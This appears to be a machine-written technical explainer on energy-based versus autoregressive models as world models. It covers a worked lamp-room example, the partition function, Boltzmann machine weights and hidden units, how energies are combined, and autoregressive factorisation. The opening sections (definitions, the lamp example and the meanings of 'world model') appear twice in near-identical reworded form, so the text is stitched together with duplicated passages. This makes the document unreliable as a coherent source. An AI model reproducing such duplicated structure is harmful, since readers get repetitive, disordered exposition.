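# Energy-Based and Autoregressive Models as World Models, and What Each Does for Coherence

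## World models, configurations and the two ways of scoring them

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that assigns a single number, called the energy, to a whole arrangement of facts, pixels or words. A low energy means that the parts fit together. An autoregressive model builds the same kind of arrangement one part at a time, and gives each part a probability based on the parts already in place. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are autoregressive and write text from left to right. Energy-based models come from statistical physics, and interest in them today rests partly on the idea that a machine needs to judge a situation as a whole to notice inconsistencies in it.

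Energy-based and autoregressive models can both serve as world models, meaning learned models of how the parts or successive states of an environment depend on one another. Researchers disagree about which kind does this better, and in particular about whether scoring a whole configuration catches contradictions that assigning probabilities step by step misses. Part of the disagreement is over terminology, so this section defines the terms first.

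### Configurations and probabilities

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as whether a lamp is on, how bright a pixel is, or which word comes fourth in a sentence. A configuration assigns a value to every variable, so a complete sentence or a complete image is a configuration. The number of possible configurations grows quickly with the number of variables. Three yes/no variables have eight configurations, and thirty have more than a billion.

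A joint distribution gives every configuration a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. It also determines conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of one thing given that another holds. For example, if 40% of days are cloudy and wet and 20% are cloudy and dry, then 60% of days are cloudy, and the probability of rain given cloud is 40/60, or two thirds.

The variables in a language model are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e (about 2.7) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and then divides each result by their total, which makes them add up to one. Raising a token's score by one therefore multiplies its probability relative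 to any other token's by about 2.7. The total is easy to compute because a computer can go through every token in the vocabulary.

### The lamp example

For example, three variables can describe a room: it is day or night, the lamp is on or off, and the room is bright or dark. The only rule connecting them is that the room is bright exactly when it is day or the lamp is on.

The configuration "night, lamp off, bright" is impossible, even though each pair of values in it is ordinary. Night with the lamp off occurs when people are asleep, night with a bright room occurs when the lamp is on, and a bright room with the lamp off occurs on any afternoon. The room's three other impossible configurations each contain a pair that never occurs, either daytime with a dark room or a lit lamp with a dark room. Someone who checked only whether each pair had ever occurred would therefore reject those three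 but accept "night, lamp off, bright".

This configuration lacks coherence, meaning that its parts do not fit together, even though every part and every pair of parts is unremarkable. Practical tasks have the same structure. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes a model that sorts each pixel of a biological image into one of five categories, including cell nucleus, nuclear membrane and cell membrane. Any pixel might reasonably be nucleus, but a labelling of the whole image makes sense only if the nuclear membranes surround the nuclei and the nuclei lie inside the cells. This cannot be judged from any single pixel.

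### What people mean by "world model"

The term has no precise definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out, and at least three uses are current.

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a world model is a simulator that takes the current state of an environment and a possible action, and predicts the next state. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines it formally as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that assigns probabilities to the next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. An agent plans by querying the transition function repeatedly to simulate courses of action before acting. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) traces the idea in psychology to Kenneth Craik's 1943 work, and notes that engineers in optimal control have used such forward models since the 1950s.

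Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gave the simulator its influential form in deep learning by splitting an agent into a large network and a small one. The large network first learned, without supervision, a compressed representation of the environment and how it changes over time. The small network, the controller, then learned to perform a task using that representation. A recent survey, also called *World Models* (2026), similarly describes the purpose of a world model as learning states that make future outcomes predictable, not just reproducing what the sensors recorded.

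People mean something different when they ask whether a language model *has* a world model. They want to know whether training on next-token prediction has left knowledge of the world's structure inside the network, even though nobody set out to build a simulator. *From Tokens to States* defines the state as the text so far, the action as the choice of the next token, and the transition as appending that token. Every autoregressive language model then satisfies the formal definition of a simulator. I would not put much weight on this, because it is true by definition.

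## World models, configurations and the two ways of scoring them

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that assigns a single number, the energy, to a whole arrangement of facts, pixels or words. A low energy means the parts fit together. An autoregressive model builds the same kind of arrangement one part at a time, assigning each part a probability given the parts already in place. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are autoregressive and write text from left to right. Energy-based models come from statistical physics, and current interest in them rests partly on the idea that a machine should judge a situation as a whole to notice inconsistencies in it.

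Both energy-based and autoregressive models can serve as world models, meaning learned models of how the parts or successive states of an environment depend on one another. Researchers disagree about which kind does this better, and especially about whether scoring a whole configuration reveals contradictions that are missed when probabilities are assigned step by step. Part of the disagreement is over terminology, so this section begins with definitions.

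### Configurations and probabilities

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as whether a lamp is on, how bright one pixel is, or which word stands fourth in a sentence. A configuration gives a value to every variable being considered, so a complete sentence or image is a configuration. The number of possible configurations grows quickly with the number of variables. Three yes/no variables have eight configurations, and thirty have more than a billion.

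A joint distribution gives every configuration a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of one thing given that another holds, can be calculated from it. For example, if 40% of days are cloudy and rainy and 20% are cloudy and dry, then 60% of days are cloudy, and the probability of rain given cloud is 40/60, or two thirds.

In a language model the variables are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.7) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive. It then divides each result by the total of all the results, so that they add up to one. Raising a token's score by one therefore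 multiplies its probability relative to any other token's by about 2.7. The total is easy to compute because the vocabulary is short enough for a computer to go through every token.

### The lamp example

Take a room with three variables: it is day or night, the lamp is on or off, and the room is bright or dark. The one rule connecting them is that the room is bright exactly when it is day or the lamp is on.

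The configuration "night, lamp off, bright" is impossible, even though each pair of values in it is ordinary. The lamp is off at night when people are asleep, the room is bright at night when the lamp is on, and the room is bright with the lamp off on any sunny afternoon. The room's three other impossible configurations are easier to spot because each contains a pair that never occurs, either daytime with a dark room or a lit lamp with a dark room. Someone who checked only whether each pair had ever occurred would reject those three but accept "night, lamp off, bright".

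This configuration lacks coherence. A configuration is coherent when its parts fit together, and it can be incoherent even when every part and every pair of parts is unremarkable. Practical tasks have a similar structure. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes a model that sorts each pixel of a biological image into one of five categories, including cell nucleus, nuclear membrane and cell membrane. Any one pixel might reasonably be labelled nucleus, but the labelling of the whole image makes sense only if the nuclear membranes surround the nuclei and the nuclei lie inside the cells, which cannot be checked by looking at a single pixel.

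### What people mean by "world model"

The term lacks a precise definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out, and at least three uses are current.

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a world model is a simulator that takes the current state of an environment and a possible action, and predicts the next state. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines it formally as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that assigns probabilities to the next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. An agent plans by querying the transition function repeatedly to simulate courses of action before it commits to one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) traces the idea in psychology to Craik's 1943 work and notes that such forward models have been standard in optimal control since the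 1950s.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave the simulator an influential form in deep learning. They split an agent into a large network and a small controller network. The large network first learned a compressed representation of the environment in space and time, without supervision. The controller then learned to perform a task using that representation. A recent survey, also titled *World Models* (2026), takes a similar view. It describes the purpose of a world model as learning states that make future outcomes predictable, which goes beyond reconstructing observations.

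People mean something different when they ask whether a language model *has* a world model. They want to know whether training on next-token prediction has left knowledge of the world's structure inside the network, even though nobody set out to build a simulator. It is possible to get a "yes" by definition. *From Tokens to States* defines the state as the text so far, the action as the choice of the next token, and the transition as appending that token. Every autoregressive language model then exactly fits the formal definition of a simulator. This settles little, because the transition only adds the chosen token to the text, and any knowledge the model has about rooms and lamps is used in choosing it.

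*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets a more demanding criterion. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and sends commands to the motors. The network uses a world model if it first computes a simplified state from the images, here the robot's situation on a floor plan, and that state is enough to determine how the robot moves. Further conditions exclude cases where such a state is a trivial by-product of the data or the task. Evidence that real networks do this is mixed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT, a language model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, as a case where representations of the world emerged. It also warns that a model can predict plausible sequences without having learned accurately what actions do.

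The remaining use of "world model", and the one closest to coherence, is a joint model of which facts go together. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) says that a network has a perfect model of its environment if, when running freely, it produces every configuration exactly as often as the environment does. The paper deliberately ignores the order in which the environment presents its configurations. This kind of model has no actions and need not represent time. For the lamp room, it is a table of how often each of the eight configurations occurs.

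These uses overlap more than people arguing about them suggest. If the variables include the current state, the action and the next state, conditioning a joint model on the first two gives a predictor of the next state. A language model likewise learns a joint distribution over token sequences. However, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* raises a problem with actions. In most households a lit lamp goes with night, and a joint model will learn this association, but switching a lamp on at noon does not make it night. Knowing which facts go together is therefore enough for judging coherence, but not always for planning.

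### Two ways of scoring a configuration

An energy-based model takes a complete configuration and returns one number, its energy. In the lamp room, a good energy function gives low energy to the four configurations that obey the rule and high energy to the four that break it. Training lowers the energy of configurations from the data and keeps the energy of others higher. To use the model, one fixes the known variables and searches for values of the rest that make the energy low. With "night" and "bright" fixed, the search should return "lamp on". Any variables can be the known ones, in any order. The search is the weak point, because a computer can try every possibility for a lamp but not for an image or a paragraph. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes this tradeoff, in which the distribution is often simpler to represent but inference takes much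 more computation. Energies also come in arbitrary units. Turning them into probabilities requires applying softmax to whole configurations, and the denominator, called the partition function, is a sum over every possible configuration.

An autoregressive model puts the variables in a fixed order and gives each one a probability given those before it. For the lamp room, it might start with day or night, then the state of the lamp, then the brightness of the room given both. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of the whole configuration. Each softmax runs over the options for one variable only, so the model never has to sum over all configurations, and it generates a new one by drawing one value after another. This procedure doesn't make incoherence inevitable, because a model that has learned the rule will give "bright" almost no probability after "night, lamp off".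 But the order does affect what the model has to learn for each step. If it has already produced "bright" and "night", only one value for the lamp is coherent, and the model has to give that value nearly all the probability.

### Where the contrast came from

The energy-based approach began with memory. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) described a network of on/off units with connections of various strengths, and assigned an energy to each state of the whole network. If the connections are symmetric, updating a unit never raises the energy, so the network settles into a state where no single change would lower it further. Hopfield set the connections so that the stored memories were states of this kind. His example is a citation to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. Given only Wannier's name and the year,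 this type of memory should recover the full reference, ideally even if the name is misspelt.

In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of runs from random starting points ended in a stored memory, and about 10% settled into stable states of no obvious meaning. A low energy shows that a configuration fits the network's connections, but such a configuration can still be meaningless.

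Ackley and colleagues turned the memory into a model that learns. In their Boltzmann machine, each unit stands for a hypothesis, which counts as accepted when the unit is on, and each connection is a weak constraint between two hypotheses. The energy measures how badly a combination of hypotheses violates the constraints. Units switch at random, with a bias towards lower energy, and training adjusts the connections until the machine's own configurations resemble those in the data. Because each connection joins only two units, the machine can't represent some rules without extra "hidden" units that correspond to nothing in the data. Ackley and colleagues give the example of three units of which an even number must be on. The lamp rule doesn't need hidden units. No single pair in "night, lamp off, bright" breaks the rule, but the energy adds up the contributions of all the pairs and units,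 and with suitable connections the total is too high.

Ackley and colleagues reported at the time that learning was very slow. The networks of that decade were also tiny. The Nobel Prize organisation's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) reports that Hopfield's 30-unit network had fewer than 500 parameters, while some current language models have more than a trillion.

In 2006, LeCun and colleagues grouped many existing methods under the name "energy-based" and pointed out that many tasks do not need probabilities. A robot choosing between left, right and straight ahead needs only the correct choice to have the lowest energy, so computing a partition function is wasted effort even when it is possible. LeCun and colleagues distinguished this from detection, where the system decides whether a configuration is acceptable by comparing its energy with a threshold. For detection,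 energies must rise as the fit gets worse, and a model that has only learned to rank the right answer first may not have that property. Checking coherence is a detection task, so having an energy function does not guarantee that a model can do it.

LeCun's 2022 position paper contrasted energy-based world models with next-token prediction. LeCun observed that a video clip has countless plausible continuations and that representing them all may be intractable, but that one can still train a system to check whether a proposed continuation is compatible with the clip. The proposed design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), does this by comparing learned representations instead of pixels. LeCun also speculated that common sense may emerge from world models that capture how observations fit together, which would let an agent detect observations that violate its model.

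LeCun raised two objections to the view that larger language models would be enough. The first was that tokens suit text but not continuous, high-dimensional signals such as video, where one cannot write down a normalised probability for every possible outcome. The second was that the models of the day could reason only in very limited ways, which he attributed to their lack of abstract internal variables over which to search for interpretations or plans. The claim about limited reasoning dates from June 2022 and no longer describes what language models can do. The objection about video concerns the form of the model, and progress with text does not resolve it. LeCun separately argued that errors accumulate as generated text grows longer.

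The two sides also use "energy-based" differently. LeCun treats the energy as fundamental and converting it into probabilities as optional, though he notes that many authors reserve the term for models that do convert it. Dai and Du mostly follow this probabilistic usage. Under it, they also count autoregressive models as energy-based, because the negative logarithms of the step-by-step probabilities add up to an energy for the whole sequence.

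## How an energy function scores a whole configuration

In the probabilistic usage, the Boltzmann distribution turns the energy E(x) of a configuration x into a probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here exp(a) means e to the power a. Z is the partition function, which is the sum of exp(−E) over all configurations, or the integral if the variables are continuous.

Z is the same number for every configuration, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

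p(x) / p(y) = exp(E(y) − E(x))

If x's energy is 1 lower than y's, x is about 2.7 times as probable as y, and if it is 4 lower, about 55 times. Ranking configurations therefore requires only their energies. Adding 10 to every energy doesn't change the probabilities, because it shrinks exp(−E) and Z by the same factor.

Multiplying every energy by a constant changes the probabilities. Many authors write exp(−βE), where β is a positive number that corresponds to one divided by temperature in physics. A larger β doesn't change how configurations rank, but it concentrates the probability on those with the lowest energies.

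LeCun and colleagues order models by how hard Z is to compute. The sum is trivial when there are few configurations, and there is an exact formula when the energy is quadratic, as it is for a bell curve. If the variables form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, the sum has exponentially many terms, but a computer can calculate it link by link. Loops among the variables usually require an approximation. In the worst cases no approximation is satisfactory, and one can only draw samples.

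### The lamp room in numbers

The lamp room example is small enough to work out exactly. A configuration's energy starts at 0. It rises by 4 if the configuration breaks the rule that the room is bright exactly when it is day or the lamp is on, and by 1 if the lamp is on by day, which is possible but wasteful. The values 4 and 1 are arbitrary.

| Time | Lamp | Room | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability |
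|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | off | dark | 0 | 1.000 | 0.292 |
| Night | off | bright | 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Night | on | dark | 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Night | on | bright | 0 | 1.000 | 0.292 |
| Day | off | dark | 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Day | off | bright | 0 | 1.000 | 0.292 |
| Day | on | dark | 5 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Day | on | bright | 1 | 0.368 | 0.107 |

The fifth column adds up to Z, which is about 3.43, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column.

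"Night, lamp off, bright" has a probability of about 0.005, or one in 190, but each pair of values in it is common. Night and lamp off occur together in the first two rows, so that pair has probability 0.292 + 0.005, or about 0.297. Night with a bright room also has probability 0.297, as does lamp off with a bright room. "Day, lamp on, bright" is possible, yet it contains the pair "day, lamp on", whose probability is only 0.109. Someone looking for rare pairs would therefore be more suspicious of this possible configuration than of the impossible one.

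The impossible room still has a probability above zero because, as LeCun and colleagues note, finite energies can only approximate a probability of exactly zero. Raising the penalty from 4 to 10 lowers the room's probability to about 0.00001. Changing β also changes it. With the original energies, it is 0.0001 when β is 2 and 0.033 when β is one half. The ranking of the eight rows is the same in both cases, so a model can have the order right and still be badly wrong about how unlikely something is.

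### The energy of a Boltzmann machine

The lamp energies came from a table, which is no use for thirty variables, let alone an image. Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines use a formula instead. Each unit i has a state s, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Each pair of units has a weight w, and each unit has a bias b:

E = −(sum over pairs of w × s × s) − (sum over units of b × s)

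Hinton's Nobel lecture slides, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), give the simplest version, which has no biases. The "goodness" of a configuration is the sum of the weights between pairs of units that are both on, and the energy is minus the goodness. A positive weight therefore lowers the energy when both its units are on, and a negative weight raises it. Dai and Du write the states as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, which changes the values of the weights and biases but not which distributions the machine can represent.

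Although the weights have no direction, Ackley and colleagues show that they can express one-way rules such as "if the lamp is on, the room is bright". To penalize breaking "if A then B" by 2 points, the energy function adds 2 points whenever A is on and subtracts 2 points whenever A and B are both on.

The lamp rule works in much the same way. The three units stand for "day", "lamp on" and "bright", and each has a bias of −4, so turning one on adds 4 to the energy. The weight between "day" and "bright" is 8, as is the weight between "lamp on" and "bright", and the weight between "day" and "lamp on" is −5. In "night, lamp off, bright", only the "bright" unit is on, so no weight applies and the energy is 4. If the lamp is on as well, the two units add 8 and their shared weight subtracts 8, which leaves an energy of 0.

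These settings reproduce seven of the eight energies in the table, but "day, lamp on, dark" comes out at 13 instead of 5. No other choice of weights and biases would do better, because the machine has only six adjustable numbers, three weights and three biases, while the table has seven independent energy differences. The mismatch is harmless here because that configuration was already nearly impossible. But the shortage of adjustable numbers grows quickly as units are added. A machine with thirty units has 435 weights and 30 biases for more than a billion configurations.

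Sometimes the shortage makes a rule impossible to express. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end and be on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down. Among the three units "first switch up", "second switch up" and "light on", an even number must be on, as in the example from Ackley and colleagues.

Weights between pairs cannot enforce this constraint because the four allowed configurations have the same total energy as the four forbidden ones, whatever the weights and biases. Each unit is on in two allowed configurations and two forbidden ones, so each bias enters both totals twice. Each pair of units is on together in one allowed configuration and in one forbidden one, where all three units are on, so each weight enters both totals once. Since the totals are equal, the machine can't give all four allowed configurations a lower energy than all four forbidden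 ones.

A hidden unit gets round this. Suppose each of the three visible units costs 4 when on, and each pair of them costs another 8 when both are on. The hidden unit costs 16 when on, but returns 16 for every visible unit that is on with it. It therefore pays to switch the hidden unit on when at least two visible units are on, and the lowest available energies are as follows:

- With no visible unit on, the energy is 0.
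- With one on, it is 4.
- With two on, it is 4 + 4 + 8 + 16 − 32, which is 0.
- With all three on, it is 12 + 24 + 16 − 48, which is 4.

The allowed configurations all get an energy of 0 and the forbidden ones all get 4. Every term still involves at most two units, but the hidden unit now represents a fact about a group of others. Strictly, the probability of a visible configuration is proportional to the sum of exp(−E) over both states of the hidden unit. Using this sum changes the 4 for a single visible unit to about 3.3 and barely changes the rest.

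The energy can also include three-way terms directly, as *Higher-Order Boltzmann Machines* does with a weight for every triple of units. A single three-way term would fix the lamp table. It would add 8 when all three units are on, and the "day" and "lamp on" pair would then lower the energy by 3 instead of raising it by 5. The drawback is the number of terms, since a thousand units form about half a million pairs but about 166 million triples. Hidden units let the machine use its capacity for the few combinations that matter, if training finds them.

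### Fixing some variables and inferring the rest

With the known values x held fixed, the same energy function also gives a probability to each possible value y of the remaining variables:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Only the partition function has changed, since Z(x) is a sum over the unknown variables alone.

The same eight energies give the probability that the lamp is on, whatever else we know. Suppose it is night and the room is bright. Two configurations remain, with energy 0 if the lamp is on and 4 if it is off. Z(x) is 1.018, so the lamp is on with probability 1/1.018, or about 0.98. If we know only that the room is bright, four configurations remain, and the probability is 0.57. If we then learn that it is day, it falls to 0.27, because daylight already explains the brightness.

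To query a Boltzmann machine, we fix ("clamp") the known units and let each of the others switch on or off at random. At temperature 1, a unit turns on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the energy with the unit off minus the energy with it on. For the lamp in a bright room at night, the gap is 4, so the probability is again 0.98. When many units are unknown, we run the machine for a long time and count how often each is on.

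In larger models, the fixed variables might be the visible part of an image or the start and goal of a robot's path, two examples from Dai and Du. Searching for the lowest energy gives a single best answer without computing Z(x), but it can miss other likely answers. If all we know is that the room is bright, "night, lamp on" and "day, lamp off" tie at energy 0. A search returns only one of them, whereas computing the probabilities shows that day is only slightly more likely than night, at 57%.

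### Combining energies

We can also combine energy functions over the same variables without retraining them. The lamp energy is already the sum of a penalty for breaking the rule and a penalty for waste. Suppose someone now sleeps in the room, and we add an energy of 3 whenever the room is bright at night. The lamp goes from being on half the time at night to about 6% of the time, and the rule about brightness still holds.

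Dai and Du describe three such operations, which correspond to logical "and", "or" and "not". In the ideal case, E_A is 0 for configurations in a set A and some large number C for all others, and E_B is defined the same way for a set B.

- For "A and B", add the energies: E_A + E_B. The sum is 0 only where both requirements hold.
- For "A or B", take the soft minimum: −log(exp(−E_A) + exp(−E_B)). This is close to the smaller of the two energies, and never more than 0.69 below it.
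- For "B but not A", subtract: E_B − E_A + C. This is 0 for members of B outside A, and at least C everywhere else.

Each operation produces another energy function, so one can nest the operations. *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020) applied them to learned image models, for example by adding the energies for "male", "black hair" and "smiling" to generate a face with all three attributes.

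Training has to cover each requirement but not every combination. Five attributes that can each take four values give 1,024 combinations but only 20 single conditions to learn. The combined model can then produce combinations that never appeared in the data.

Energies can be combined exactly for "and" if the attributes are independent of each other once the image is known, which holds if each is simply a fact about the image. Suppose we have an energy E(x) for faces in general and an energy E(x | c) for faces with each attribute c. Bayes' rule then gives the energy for several attributes at once as E(x) plus the sum of the differences E(x | c) − E(x), up to a constant. Adding the conditional energies for three attributes without subtracting E(x) would count the general requirement of looking like a face three times.

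### When combination fails

The lamp room shows what goes wrong if one ignores that condition. Suppose each of the three pairs of variables is modelled separately, with minus the logarithm of the pair's probability as its energy. Every pair in the ordinary "night, lamp off, dark" has probability 0.297, and so does every pair in the impossible "night, lamp off, bright", so the energies add up to 3.64 for both. "Day, lamp on, bright" is possible but gets 4.05, so the sum ranks it below an impossible room. Adding energies only combines what the parts have captured, and none of these three parts captured the rule. The Boltzmann machine above also has only pairwise weights, but it gets these cases right because its weights were chosen together, taking the whole configuration into account.

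Combining energies can also fail when their scales don't match. Separately trained energies come in unrelated units, so someone has to choose a weight for each before adding them. If the penalty for wasting electricity were ten times too large, "day, lamp on, bright" would have energy 10 while "night, lamp off, bright" would still have 4, and the combined model would rank the impossible configuration above the wasteful one.

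Adding a constant to one model's energy doesn't change that model's own distribution, but it does change the model's weight in an "or" mixture. In an example from Dai and Du, a plain soft minimum of the energies of a narrow and a broad distribution gives the broad one 72% of the probability instead of half. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) reports a similar imbalance with two energies trained separately on clusters of points in a plane, and attributes it to a small mismatch in normalisation.

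The same experiment shows what happens when requirements joined by "and" conflict. The two sets of clusters had different centres, so no point had low energy under both functions, and the samples from the sum settled on a ring of compromise points between the centres. A sum of energies has a lowest point even when nothing meets all the requirements, so the separate energies have to be checked to see whether that point meets them.

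"Not" can fail more basically. Subtracting A's energy favours configurations unlike A, and there may be infinitely many of them, in which case Z is infinite and no distribution exists. The 2020 image paper found that negation alone produced chaotic textures that lacked the unwanted attribute but didn't depict anything. The remedy is to subtract from an energy that keeps the result realistic, and not to subtract too much. *Energy Generative Modeling* subtracted 0.35 times the energy for A from the energy for B. Of 5,000 samples, 4,973 landed near B's centres and none near A's.

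Finally, a correctly combined energy may be impossible to sample from. The configurations that satisfy every requirement can occupy a tiny region far from the typical examples of any single requirement, and a sampler that moves in small steps may never reach it. Dai and Du recommend starting from a smoothed version of the energy and sharpening it gradually. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, already provide a series of smoothed energies. But adding the smoothed energies for separate requirements at each stage does not give the smoothed version of their sum, so the sampler needs further correction steps.

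### Energies without probabilities

So far the energy has defined a probability distribution, but LeCun regards this as optional. In *Machine Learning and Pattern Recognition*, LeCun (2004) called normalisation in high-dimensional spaces "silly". He gave much the same advice in an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, also titled *World Models*, recommending that researchers abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones.

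*Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), discusses the example of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. The reconstruction error can serve as the energy. If the error is small for data like the training data and large elsewhere, the energy separates the two, and LeCun calls it a "contrast function". If the error is zero everywhere, the network has only learned to copy its input, and the energy carries no information.

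Such an energy need not correspond to any distribution. Suppose the inputs can be any real numbers and the reconstruction error never exceeds 5. Then exp(−E) never falls below exp(−5), and adding it up over an infinite space gives an infinite Z. We can still use the energy to rank two inputs or flag one as odd. Neither task needs a finite Z, so requiring one would exclude this function unnecessarily. With finitely many configurations, as in the lamp room, any finite energies give a finite Z.

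Models are harder to combine when they output unnormalised energies instead of probabilities. LeCun's 2004 talk listed compositionality first among the strengths of probabilistic models. LeCun and colleagues also warned that separately trained energies have no common scale, and that the only consistent way to calibrate them is to turn them into normalised probabilities. One can still add unnormalised energies, and Dai and Du suggest treating the sum as an objective to minimise. The minimum satisfies all the requirements that the energies encode, provided those requirements are compatible. When they conflict, the weight on each energy determines which requirement takes priority, and the energies provide no basis for choosing the weights.

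## How an autoregressive model builds a configuration one part at a time

An autoregressive model avoids the partition function Z by turning scores into probabilities for one variable at a time. It relies on the chain rule of probability, which for three variables reads:

p(x1, x2, x3) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × p(x3 | x1, x2)

Each additional variable adds one factor. The chain rule holds for every joint distribution and any order of the variables, so this factorization is exact.

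A neural network supplies the factors. It takes the parts already in place, called the prefix, and computes a score s(v) for each value v that the next variable could have. Softmax then gives:

p(v | prefix) = exp(s(v)) / (sum of exp(s(w)) over every possible value w)

This has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, with −s(v) as the energy, but the denominator sums over only the options for one variable. Dividing at every step like this is called local normalisation, whereas global normalisation divides once, by a sum over whole configurations.

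Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, note that local normalisation is enough to normalise the whole distribution. The probabilities of all configurations can be summed one variable at a time, starting with the last. For any given prefix, the probabilities of the last variable's values add up to one, so that variable drops out of the sum. The same then happens with the variable before it, and so on back to the first, which leaves a total of one.

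### The lamp room in two orders

The lamp room's energies determine the exact factors. Breaking the brightness rule adds 4 to the energy, and having the lamp on by day adds 1. The table shows two orders for building the impossible room "night, lamp off, bright".

| Step | Order: time, lamp, brightness | Order: brightness, time, lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night: 0.594 | Bright: 0.696 |
| 2 | Lamp off, given night: 0.500 | Night, given bright: 0.427 |
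| 3 | Bright, given night and lamp off: 0.018 | Lamp off, given bright and night: 0.018 |
| Product | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |

Both products match the probability calculated from the energy. In each order, the contradiction appears only in the third factor, because it isn't complete until the last variable is set.

### Training and sampling

Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model to make the training data as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability. The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per step. For the ordinary room "night, lamp off, dark", the terms are 0.521 for night, 0.693 for the lamp and 0.018 for the darkness, which add up to 1.232. Each term measures how well the network predicted one variable, and computing it requires only that step's softmax.

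The training is exact in the sense that this sum is the model's true negative log-likelihood, not an approximation. Training may still not find the best possible network.

The steps can also run in parallel during training, because the whole text is already known and the network doesn't have to produce the fourth word before predicting the fifth. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use causal masking, which stops each position from using later ones. A single pass over 1,000 tokens therefore yields all 1,000 predictions.

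The model has to generate the parts in order, because each choice becomes part of the next prefix. In the lamp room, it picks night with probability 0.594, then picks the lamp's state using the probabilities given night, then picks the brightness using the probabilities given night and that lamp state. One pass produces an exact sample, meaning that each configuration comes up with the probability the model gives it. A Boltzmann machine has to update the same units repeatedly before its configurations appear with the right frequencies.

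An exact sample from the model can still represent the world poorly if the network has learned the wrong probabilities. Errors may also build up during generation because the model is trained on prefixes from real text but generates from prefixes of its own output, a mismatch known as exposure bias.

### What each step has to absorb

In the lamp room, neither penalty depends on the time of day alone, yet night is more likely than day. The sum of exp(−E) is 2.037 over the four night-time configurations and 1.393 over the four daytime ones, so night has probability 0.594. Day is less likely because one of its two sensible completions, the one with the lamp on, is wasteful. The probability at the first step therefore already includes a sum over everything that could come later.

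The order of the parts determines how much each step has to account for. When brightness comes last, its step depends only on the brightness rule, which gives probability 0.982 to the value that fits and 0.018 to the other. The lamp's step then depends only on the waste penalty, so the lamp is on with probability 0.5 at night and 0.27 by day.

Putting brightness first gives the same distribution, but the steps are more complicated and the network has more to learn. The probability of a bright room then depends on both penalties. The probability of night is 0.427 if the room is bright and 0.976 if it is dark. The probability that the lamp is on is still 0.27 by day, but at night it is 0.982 in a bright room and 0.018 in a dark one.

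Dai and Du describe this as the drawback of the autoregressive method. In an energy-based model, the exact probability of the next variable is a ratio of two sums over all possible completions, and these sums are generally as hard to compute as Z. An autoregressive network learns to output this probability directly, without computing the sums. This makes training and sampling easy, but it loses the compact energy function. The exact conditional probabilities can be complicated functions of the whole prefix even when the energy is simple, and they change with the order of the variables. In general, one cannot recover the parameters of an underlying energy function from the trained network.

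The complication arises because summing out a variable links the variables that depended on it. Suppose two lamps share a fuse but are otherwise unrelated. The energy function needs a term linking each lamp to the fuse, but none linking the lamps to each other. But if the model generates the fuse last, its step for the second lamp must depend on the first, because a lit first lamp is evidence that the fuse is intact. With hundreds of variables and many shared causes, a step may have to depend on nearly every variable before it.

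Biazzo (2023), in *The autoregressive neural network architecture of the Boltzmann distribution*, calculated the exact size of such a network. He started from an energy with only pairwise weights and biases and rewrote each conditional probability as a neural network. The first layer is small and uses the energy's weights and biases. The next layer must cover every configuration of the variables still to come, and at step i of N there are 2^(N − i) of them. With thirty variables, the energy has 465 weights and biases, but the exact network for the first step has to cover more than 500 million configurations.

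This is the size of a general exact construction, and some energies allow a much smaller one. In the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet, every pair of units has the same weight. Only the number of remaining units in each state therefore matters, and the number of parameters in the exact autoregressive network grows only as the square of the number of units. For other energies, Biazzo suggests replacing the huge layer with an ordinary network of manageable size. The result would be approximate, with accuracy that depends on the network and the problem.

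A fixed order also makes some questions harder to answer. Suppose a model generates the time, then the state of the lamp, then the brightness of the room. It gives the probability of a bright room directly only if the time and the state of the lamp are both known. Inferring whether the lamp is on from "night" and "bright" requires computing the probability of the whole configuration with the lamp on and with it off, then comparing the two. With many unknown variables, there are too many combinations of values to try.

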